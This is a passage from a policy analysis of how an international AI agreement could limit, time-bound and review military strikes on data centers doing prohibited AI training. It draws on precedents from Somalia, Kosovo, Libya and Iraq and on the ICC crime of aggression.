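Zengerle reports that the president has asked to raise the defense budget from about $950 billion to $1.5 trillion, with another $67 billion for the war. Current government funding expires on 11 December. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, summarized in EconoTimes' *US Congress Should Use Budget Deadline to Limit Iran War* (2026), proposes barring money for new attacks on Iran while continuing to pay for the defense of American forces and allies. That exception answers the usual charge that cutting funds abandons the troops, but Iran and the United States have each described much of what they do in the Gulf as defense.

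The best precedent is Somalia, the operation that gave mission creep its name. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, Congress funded the mission only until 31 March 1994, and the troops left just before then. President Clinton had already promised to leave by that date, but the funding limit was still useful because it held him to his promise when another setback in Mogadishu could have become a reason to stay.

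Funding limits would do almost nothing to restrain a first strike on an AI facility. The June 2025 raid on Iran, for example, took one night and used bombs the Air Force already owned. Funding limits would matter only if the strike turned into a campaign.

Germany has stronger rules. Under a 2005 law, the government must get the Bundestag's consent before sending soldiers into armed operations, and its request must specify the task, the area, the maximum number of troops, the cost and the duration. The Bundestag can withdraw its consent at any time by a simple majority, and the chancellor has no veto. In Britain, holding a parliamentary vote before military action is only a custom. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against bombing Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron complied, but Theresa May ordered strikes there in 2018 without asking the House first. A coalition against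 dangerous AI could require every participating government to follow something like the German rule. China's legislature would not refuse the Communist Party's leaders on such a question, so the requirement would bind the two leading members very unequally.

### An end date for the two data centers

Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets no expiry date for a Protective Action. The omission is odd, because the agreement lets emergency changes to the technical definitions last only 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. A bombing campaign based on such a change could continue for years.

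A sixty-day limit would be too long. The table shows the time from the first strike in each of the three campaigns to some of the steps that widened it.

| Campaign | Step | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo 1999 | NATO in effect extends the bombing to all of Yugoslavia | 7 |
| Kosovo 1999 | NATO bombs the state broadcaster | 31 |
| Kosovo 1999 | NATO first attacks the electricity grid | 41 |
| Libya 2011 | Three leaders declare that NATO must continue while Gaddafi holds power | 27 |
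| Iran 2026 | Trump demands unconditional surrender | 7 |

All of these came before a 60-day limit would have expired. A vote on day 30 would have come before about half of them, and a vote on day 5 before all of them, but no coalition can repair its mistakes, gather evidence and hold a serious debate in five days. The coalition therefore needs both an end date and a fixed list of targets. The list governs the first weeks, and the end date keeps members from living indefinitely with a stretched reading of the list.

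Four more paragraphs would add an expiry rule to the sample clause:

10. This permission ends thirty days after the first strike. If no strike has taken place within sixty days of its adoption, it ends then.
11. It may be renewed for thirty days at a time, and no more than twice, by two thirds of the member states that have not used force under it.
12. A renewal cannot add sites, targets or conditions.
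13. A ceasefire or pause does not stop the count or restart it.

Thirty days is enough to bomb both sites, bomb them again if engineers restore the power, and still complete the fourteen days without electricity that would end the permission early. Paragraph 13 deals with what happened in Washington on 1 May. The Reagan administration had used a similar method in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, when it treated each clash with Iran as a separate event with its own 60-day limit.

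Suppose the coalition strikes, and by day 25 Site A is offline but engineers have twice reconnected Site B. The members that took part ask for a renewal and will probably get it. Their commander also wants to hit the warehouse where trucks took the 50,000 missing chips. A renewal can't cover the warehouse, so striking it requires a new mandate. The permission ends on day 90 whatever has happened. Any member that has concluded only a new government will solve the problem then has to ask the others to vote for regime change, and most would probably refuse.

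If only members that stayed out of the fighting vote on renewal, the attackers cannot renew their own permission, but some of the voters may side with the target because they are its customers. Others may trade their votes for concessions, as permanent members of the Security Council have done with renewals. Requiring a two-thirds vote instead of unanimity prevents any single government from demanding concessions by threatening to block renewal.

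### Could the target simply wait?

An enemy that cares more about the outcome than the attacker does can wait even when there is no deadline, because voters and the expense of war eventually force the attacker to set one. The usual objection to an end date is that it lets the enemy know how long to hold out. Critics said this when Obama announced in December 2009 that American troops would start leaving Afghanistan in July 2011. The Taliban did outlast the Americans, but that took until 2021.

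Waiting out a time limit also helps an AI company less than it helps guerrillas. Guerrillas who hide for three months still have their weapons and may have recruited more fighters, but a company that keeps its chips switched off for three months has trained nothing in that time. If the mandate aims to delay training, as it should, the company is complying with it by waiting.

The objection is stronger for the missing chips. Algorithms would keep improving while the chips sat in a warehouse, and at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, 50,000 chips could do as much after 90 days as about 66,000 could at the start. The owners could start using them on day 91. But even running together at full speed, the chips would take more than three weeks to perform 10^26 operations. That should leave time for a new vote if the members had agreed beforehand to meet within a week of any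 report that training had resumed. Chips scattered in small clusters would be hard to find whether or not the operation had a deadline.

A deadline could also make the attack heavier. A commander with thirty days may prefer to destroy as much as possible in the first week instead of striking once and seeing whether the target government gives in. The list of sites limits the damage, and that government can end the attack by leaving the power off, but the risk remains. Shorter permissions would increase it, which is another reason not to go much below thirty days.

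The expiry rule would be hardest to defend to someone who thinks superintelligence may be weeks away. If that person is right and the renewal vote fails on day 30, everyone could die. But the forecast could also have been wrong on day 1, and the vote is the first chance for governments that did not order the attack to compare that forecast with what the bombing found. If the evidence is as good as the attackers think, they should be able to persuade two thirds of their own allies. A government that failed to persuade them could still claim self-defense and keep bombing, as the United States and Israel did without any mandate in 2026, but it would be fighting in its own name and would have lost its allies' promise not to impose sanctions.

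## Reviewing an operation afterwards

A government that keeps bombing after its mandate has expired may later be held accountable. Six bodies had the chance to judge the wars in Kosovo, Libya and Iraq. None of them punished anyone, and only the Independent International Commission on Kosovo said directly whether a war was legal.

| Body | Who created it | Access and powers | Time taken | Result | What followed |
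|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Commission on Kosovo | Sweden's prime minister | No power to demand evidence | 14 months, to October 2000 | The war was illegal but legitimate | Canada's commission on intervention took up the question |
| Yugoslav war crimes tribunal's committee | The tribunal's prosecutor | Documents only, mostly public | 13 months, to June 2000 | Advice not to investigate NATO | The prosecutor accepted the advice |
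| International Court of Justice | UN Charter | Binding judgments between states that consent | 5½ years, to December 2004 | No jurisdiction | No ruling on whether the war was legal |
| European Court of Human Rights (Banković) | European governments, by treaty | Binding judgments, including compensation | 2 years, to December 2001 | No jurisdiction | No payment to the families |
| UN commission on Libya | UN Human Rights Council | Interviews, site visits, partial answers from NATO | 1 year, to March 2012 | 60 civilian deaths in five strikes, some unexplained | NATO did not investigate in Libya |
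| Iraq Inquiry | British prime minister | Full government records, no power to compel witnesses | 7 years, to July 2016 | The invasion was not a last resort | New guidance for officials, no prosecutions |

### NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia never reached a trial

Göran Persson, the Swedish prime minister, proposed the Kosovo commission two months after the bombing ended. Its chairmen were Carl Tham, a Swedish politician, and Richard Goldstone, a South African judge who had been the Yugoslav tribunal's first prosecutor. They could not demand documents, but they had no government to protect. RFE/RL reported that they judged the war illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because the allies had tried every diplomatic option. The second judgment is open to doubt, because NATO had put little effort into writing an agreement Serbia could sign.

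The Kosovo Report was meant to discourage similar interventions and said that Kosovo taught "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution". Most people remember only its phrase "illegal but legitimate", which any government can use to justify its own war.

In May 1999, while NATO was still bombing Yugoslavia, ICTY prosecutor Louise Arbour formed a committee to advise on whether to investigate the alliance. The committee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* states that members worked entirely from documents, did not visit Yugoslavia, and tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest. In February 2000 the committee sent NATO questions about particular incidents. Three months later it received a general reply that did not address those incidents.

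The committee advised against any investigation. It found that in every case either the law was unclear or investigators were unlikely to gather enough evidence to charge anyone. Arbour's successor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she accepted the advice (Amnesty International 2000). The point about evidence is weak, because prosecutors normally gather evidence by investigating. But Del Ponte had good reason to doubt that NATO governments would hand over their files.

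The committee also missed most of what matters for mission creep. It concentrated on incidents in which civilians died. An analyst listed power stations, communications sites and other targets but found very little information about them, so nobody examined how NATO had moved from bombing air defenses to bombing the electricity grid. The committee did not examine in detail whether NATO had been entitled to go to war, because the tribunal had no jurisdiction over that.

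The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN tribunal's prosecutor defended the strike on the state broadcaster, RTS, with reasoning that could help an attacker whose target list is growing. It doubted that propaganda alone made the building a lawful target, but accepted it as part of a military communications network. The station was back on the air within hours, which made the military gain look small beside 16 deaths. The committee answered that the strike had to be judged as part of the attack on the whole network. By that method, a strike becomes easier to defend as the campaign gets bigger, because a bigger campaign offers a larger military advantage to set against the same deaths.

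The committee did better in reviewing the strike on the Chinese embassy. Cohen and Shelton had told Congress that nobody noticed the error at any stage of the target review. But the committee reported that an intelligence officer had suspected, very late, that the planners had the wrong location. The officer tried to raise the problem, but the warning never reached a manager senior enough to stop the strike.

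The International Court of Justice never ruled on whether NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia was lawful. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members there in April 1999. That June the judges said the bombing raised "very serious issues of international law", but they dropped the cases against the United States and Spain because neither had agreed to let the Court hear such a dispute. In December 2004 the Court dismissed the other eight cases, ruling that Yugoslavia had not been a UN member in 1999 and so had no right to sue there.

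Six people from Belgrade, most of them relatives of those killed when NATO bombed the Serbian state broadcaster RTS, sued 17 NATO members at the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2001, in Banković, the court refused to hear the case. It held that a government's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights apply mainly on its own territory, and that bombing a city does not bring the people there under the bomber's jurisdiction. The court has since partly moved away from this position. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for attacks on parts of Ukraine that Russian troops did not control.

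The owners of the two data centers in the running example would face similar obstacles. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the European Convention. Among the permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so a suit against any of the others would need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction.

### What investigators could see in Libya and Iraq

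On 25 February 2011, the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments separate from the Security Council, voted to create the UN commission on Libya. The Council's president appointed its three members on 15 March, four days before the bombing began, but they could not do much work inside Libya until that December.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Libya* (2014), first delivered in March 2012, concluded that NATO had not deliberately targeted civilians and had run a highly precise campaign. NATO aircraft flew 17,939 armed sorties, and the commission looked closely at 20 strikes. Five of these killed a total of 60 civilians, 34 of them in the town of Majer on 8 August 2011, where the first strike killed 16 people and a second killed 18 more after rescuers arrived.

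NATO described four of the five places as command posts or troop staging areas. The commissioners visited them and found no physical sign of either, and witnesses denied that the sites had any military use. NATO did not give the commissioners enough information to tell whether it had relied on bad intelligence or failed to take precautions, so they reached no conclusion and asked NATO to investigate. The visits also helped NATO, because the commissioners confirmed that Gaddafi's government had lied about civilian deaths and received a credible report that its forces had carried children's bodies from a morgue to the scene of an airstrike.

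Human Rights Watch (2012) studied eight NATO strikes on homes in Libya that killed 72 people, 24 of them children. It asked NATO to publish its own investigations and compensate the families. NATO replied that its mandate had ended. NATO's legal adviser had earlier asked the UN commissioners, if they discussed NATO, to state clearly that it had committed no war crimes.

The Human Rights Council had asked its commission on Libya to investigate human rights violations, so the commission never considered whether Resolution 1973 authorized the bombing of Sirte. A British parliamentary committee that reported in 2016 was the first official body to seriously examine whether the operation had gone beyond its purpose, and it could assess only British policy.

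Britain's Iraq Inquiry had the best access of the six. According to Access to Law's *Iraq Inquiry*, the inquiry began on 30 July 2009 and published its 12-volume report on 6 July 2016. Its members were Privy Counsellors, senior public figures whom the government trusts with secret papers. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, chose them and at first wanted them to work in private.

Chilcot (2016), the chairman of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, reported in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* that Britain had joined the invasion before the peaceful options were exhausted, and that there had been no imminent threat. He said the government had undermined the Security Council's authority while claiming to uphold it. The inquiry expressed no view on whether the war was legal, because only a recognized court could settle that.

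The private papers also contained evidence about motives, which photographs of bombed buildings could not have provided. In December 2001 Tony Blair suggested to Washington that they work on a "clever strategy" for regime change in Iraq. In July 2002 he promised President Bush that he would be with him "whatever", although he listed changes that a coalition would need. Britain's public case was about weapons. Blair may well have believed that Iraq had them, so the papers are consistent with mixed motives as well as with pretext.

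The Iraq Inquiry's evidence took years to publish. Chilcot told the Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "quite difficult exchanges about the release of Government documents", above all cabinet minutes and Blair's messages to Bush. The government gave way in 2014 but insisted, as the inquiry recorded, that the release set no precedent. The next inquiry may therefore have to argue for the same kinds of papers again.

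*Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017), a report by PACAC, a committee of MPs, examined other causes of the delay, including the inquiry's very broad scope, its small staff, and the custom of letting people answer criticisms before publication. The MPs recommended that Parliament approve the terms, timetable and budget of future inquiries before they start.

A Dutch commission was much quicker. Led by Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch supreme court, it investigated the Netherlands' political support for the same war in less than a year. It concluded in January 2010 that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law. The commission had less to examine, since the Netherlands sent no troops to the invasion. Still, its finding suggests that an inquiry can judge legality if its members are willing to.

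### The crime of aggression

The most severe form of review would be to put the leaders on trial. At Nuremberg in 1946, Allied judges convicted German leaders of crimes against peace, the older name for aggression. In 1998, governments put aggression under the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court but postponed defining it. They agreed on a definition in 2010 at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*. According to the Nuremberg Academy, they also decided that the Court could not try the crime until 30 members had ratified the change and the members had held another vote. The Court gained that power in July 2018.

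Plachta (2025), in *ICC Assembly of States Parties Fails to Amend the Rome Statute*, summarizes the crime of aggression as planning, preparing, initiating or executing a manifest act of aggression. Only someone able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, which covers presidents, defense ministers and top commanders but not pilots. An act of aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state in breach of the UN Charter, and the Rome Statute lists bombardment as an example. The act is a crime only if its "character, gravity and scale" make it a manifest violation of the Charter.

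The word "manifest" keeps small clashes and honestly disputed cases out of court. An unauthorized missile strike on two data centers would probably fall below that threshold. It would be a bombardment, but it would be short and cause few deaths, and its defenders could cite the long-running dispute over when a threat becomes imminent. A campaign to overthrow the government would very probably exceed the threshold, so the law comes close to separating the limited operation from the expanded one. The distinction would be less clear if a coalition exceeded a Security Council authorization, since lawyers disagreed about whether NATO had done so in Libya.

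The Court can try very few leaders for aggression. Unless the Security Council refers the case, it cannot try aggression committed by citizens of a non-member state or on a non-member's territory. When members activated the Court's jurisdiction over the crime, they gave the same protection to members that had not ratified the Kampala amendments. The American Society of International Law counted 49 ratifications among the Court's 125 members as of July 2025. If attacker and victim must both have ratified, the Court covers about 6 percent of the possible pairs of attacking and attacked UN members. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran are not members of the Court.

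Britain and France, two of the International Criminal Court's strongest supporters in other matters, have not ratified its amendments on the crime of aggression. The Security Council can refer a case involving any country to the Court, but the Council's permanent members would veto a case against themselves.

The ICC has jurisdiction over its other three crimes if they happened on the territory of a member, or of a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Ukraine had accepted it years before joining, so in 2023 the Court could issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, although Russia isn't a member. Opinio Juris' *A Historic Chance Missed* (2025) describes a proposal from a cross-regional group of states to apply the same rule to aggression. If it had passed, an American or Chinese president who attacked a member country to stop its AI development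 might have faced a charge.

The proposal did not pass. The Court's member states met in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025 and adopted a resolution, *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2025), that started a longer review. ASIL notes that some governments want to close the gap in the Court's jurisdiction, while others want to keep the Kampala compromise. *Outcome of the Special Session*, by GIPA, a group that campaigns for prosecuting aggression, names France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan among the states that blocked progress. The member states will discuss the issue again in 2027 and hold another special session in 2029. The Court has never opened an investigation into aggression.

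Governments can also create a court for a single war. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Court of Human Rights, agreed to create a special tribunal for Russia's aggression. This option depends on the attacked country having powerful allies, and a country accused of endangering humanity might not have them.

The ICC could still try war crimes committed during a strike on a member's territory, whatever the attacker's nationality. That jurisdiction could apply if a coalition killed engineers or ignored the patients who depended on a shared data center, but not if it followed the laws of war while bombing the country to replace its government.

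### The draft agreement's review

Under paragraph 9 of Article XII, the Executive Council reviews every Protective Action for compliance with the article. If it finds that an action was "not necessary, proportionate, or properly targeted", it may take measures against the state responsible. Scher and colleagues write that this review is needed to prevent abuse of the article. It is an improvement on Resolution 1973, which provided for reports but not for a judgment on whether the action complied.

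Review has the same weakness as the process for ending an operation. The Council decides by consensus and at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself. If both attacked together, they would be the only judges of their own operation. The text sets no deadline for a review, gives the Council no right to see targeting files and doesn't require it to publish anything.

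The remedies come from the article on disputes, which mainly concerns countries that build forbidden AI, so they are poorly suited to an attacker that goes too far. The Council can call for sanctions or Protective Actions, restrict a state's AI activity, or make it give up hardware. It cannot order an attacker to stop, withdraw troops or pay for a destroyed hospital, and it cannot suspend the attacker's permission to use force.

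Taking away a government's hardware might work better than it first appears. If the government bombed a rival's data centers to win the AI race, losing some of its own chips would cancel part of the gain. But if it wanted territory or a friendlier neighbor, losing a few thousand chips would matter little. Sanctions are the remedy most likely to hurt the government, but the Council can only call for them.

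The sentence about consequences also omits the abuse that matters most here, using force as a pretext for regime change. The Council may review compliance with the whole article, which bans such pretexts, but that sentence mentions only necessity, proportion and targeting. A government could strike only permitted targets as the first stage of overthrowing a neighboring government, and argue that the Council had no power to penalize it for its motive.

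An attacked country can complain about misuse under the dispute procedure only if it belongs to the agreement, but countries outside the agreement are more likely targets.

An earlier online version of the article also required the Executive Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties. The conference could not overrule the Council, but the two leading powers would have had to give the reasons to every member, including the small ones. The later draft keeps a conference every three years to assess the whole agreement. Members could discuss a strike there, but possibly not until long after it happened.

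Scher and colleagues borrowed much of their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can refer disputes to the International Court of Justice. Their draft omits that step. Including it would keep cases between members from collapsing as Yugoslavia's did, though Washington and Beijing would probably refuse it. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might expand crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build ASI. They propose nothing similar for a leader who uses ASI as an excuse for a war.

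### Does the prospect of review change anything?

In early 2003 Britain's armed forces and civil service both asked for clearer advice on whether invading Iraq was lawful. Britain had recently joined the ICC, and Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, wanted an unequivocal answer for his troops. Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, had written on 7 March that there was a reasonable case that the war was legal. In response to the requests, he told them that the better view was that it was legal. The prospect of later judgment led to a firmer opinion, and the invasion went ahead on schedule.

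In his advice of 7 March, Goldsmith considered who might take the government to court, including on a charge of aggression. He warned that regime change could not be the objective of the war, and told ministers to remember this when choosing targets and speaking in public. But he added that Britain could remove Saddam Hussein if that was a necessary and proportionate way to disarm Iraq. A lawyer advising on Article XII could give the same advice, and a coalition could follow it and still overthrow a government.

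Goldsmith also noted that British forces had joined Desert Fox and the Kosovo war on advice that the legal case for each was no more than reasonably arguable. No court had ruled against either operation. The lack of a ruling did some harm, because officials treated it as a reason to accept a doubtful argument again.

Libya is another test of whether reviewing one war changes how a government conducts the next. The Iraq Inquiry's public hearings ended in February 2011, a few weeks before the bombing of Libya began, and ministers knew what the witnesses had said. Cameron's government behaved differently from Blair's at the start. It published a note on the legal basis and won a Commons vote by 557 to 13 within days. The operation still grew, so the inquiry seems to have improved how ministers entered the war but to have had little effect on what they did once it was under way.

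In 2013 MPs refused to approve strikes on Syria, and many of them mentioned Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry had not yet reported, so the memory of a failed war probably influenced them more than any formal finding. After the report came out in 2016, the Ministry of Defence wrote a handbook for officials planning operations. The Commons voted 439 to 70 against a motion to hold Tony Blair to account. In 2017 the High Court blocked a private prosecution of Blair because aggression was not a crime in English law.

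The evidence of deterrence is better for the treatment of civilians. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments tended to kill fewer civilians deliberately after joining the ICC, though governments that join may already be improving, so it is hard to establish that joining was the cause. NATO also took more care in Libya than in Kosovo. In Libya it used only precision-guided weapons, and it told the UN commissioners that it had not struck anywhere it had reason to expect civilian deaths. Criticism of the Kosovo campaign may have contributed, but so did better weapons and the embarrassment of killing people in a war to protect them.

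Fear of review seems to restrain officials best when they face a clear rule that somebody will check, such as a ban on cluster bombs or a limit on civilian deaths. "Do not let the purpose grow" is too vague, because an official approving the next target rarely thinks that this is the one that breaks the rule. A review aimed at mission creep therefore needs a definite standard, such as a list of authorized places that a panel will compare with the places attacked.

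### A review panel for the two data centers

The sample clause for the two data centers already has a map, an end date and a vote on renewal. A review could use all of them:

14. Before the first strike, the member states that will not take part shall elect five people to review the operation. None of the five may be a citizen of a participating state or of the country under attack.
15. Within 48 hours of each strike, the state that carried it out shall give the panel its file on the target. The file shall include the reason for the strike, the expected harm and the name of the official who approved it. The panel shall treat a strike without a file as a breach of this permission.
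16. The panel shall publish a list of every place struck on day 25, and a full report within a year.
17. Before the first strike, participating states shall deposit $500 million. The panel shall use it to pay injured civilians and the families of the dead, whether or not a strike broke these rules.
18. If the panel finds a breach, other members may impose sanctions on the state responsible, and that state shall not take part in any operation like this one for five years.

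Electing the panel before the operation prevents anyone from choosing judges to suit a known result. The Libya commission shows that this is possible, since its members were in place before the bombing began. But early selection isn't enough, because the commission had no authority to ask whether the war had gone beyond its mandate. The clause explicitly assigns the panel that question.

The rule about missing files matters most. NATO gave the Yugoslav tribunal's committee a general reply and the Libya commission thin explanations. Both times the result was no finding, so NATO benefited from saying little. Under paragraph 15, saying nothing would count against the attacker. That would be unfair in a criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove guilt, but it is reasonable when the penalty is sanctions or exclusion from the next operation. The files should also be easy to produce, because modern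 air forces compile one for nearly every planned target.

Governments will object that the files would reveal spies and satellites. The panel could let them black out how they learned something, but not what they claimed to know or who approved the attack. Some would still refuse to hand over the files and accept the finding of a breach. Refusing in public would at least do them some political damage, especially if they had promised voters a narrow operation.

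The first deadline, at twenty-five days, comes five days before the members vote on renewal. That is far too short to judge motives or intelligence, so the panel would only list the places struck and compare them with the map. Members would then know before the vote whether the warehouse or its power line was on the list. Questions about purpose would wait for the full report, due within a year. That is tight, but the Kosovo commission, the Libya commission and the Dutch investigation each took about that long.

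The payments have a US precedent. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the families of the three people killed and to the roughly 15 injured, an average of $250,000 each. It paid China another $28 million for the damage. NATO governments made no such offer to the families of the 16 people who died in the bombing of RTS, the Serbian state broadcaster. Those families had none of China's leverage over Washington. If the money is deposited in advance, compensation does not depend on the victims' leverage. At the embassy rate, a $500 million deposit would cover 1,000 casualties and leave half for homes and civilian services.

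Getting compensation through a court is much slower. In 2005 the International Court of Justice ruled against Uganda over its war in the Congo, but it took until 2022 to set the amount at $325 million.

The owners of the data centers should get nothing for chips that were used to break the limit. But if the panel finds that no prohibited training was taking place, the attackers should replace everything they destroyed. At the larger site, the chips alone would cost about $3 billion. That would give a finance ministry a reason to scrutinize the intelligence before the strike.

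The United States or China could still ignore the panel, as the British and American governments ignored Blix. The five-year exclusion would matter more to a middle-sized member that wanted to keep its standing in the coalition.

People who think superintelligence is close have little reason to fear that these measures will deter a government from a strike that humanity needs. The clause does not punish a strike on the two listed sites for having been unnecessary, and a $3 billion bill would hardly stop a government that sincerely expects human extinction. The leaders most likely to hesitate are those who doubt their own evidence or want to strike an unlisted target.

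The attack may also destroy the evidence. A panel judging whether the danger was real would need the training code and the logs of what the machines were doing, which are stored on drives in the buildings the coalition is bombing. Evidence on captured equipment could be lost too, because the sample clause requires the coalition to destroy chips and forbids it to copy models. The panel should be able to examine captured drives before they are destroyed and keep the logs, but never a working model. If nothing survives the bombing, the panel will have to rely on electricity records, observers who watched the gates before the attack, and notes the attackers made before they were sure anyone would read them.
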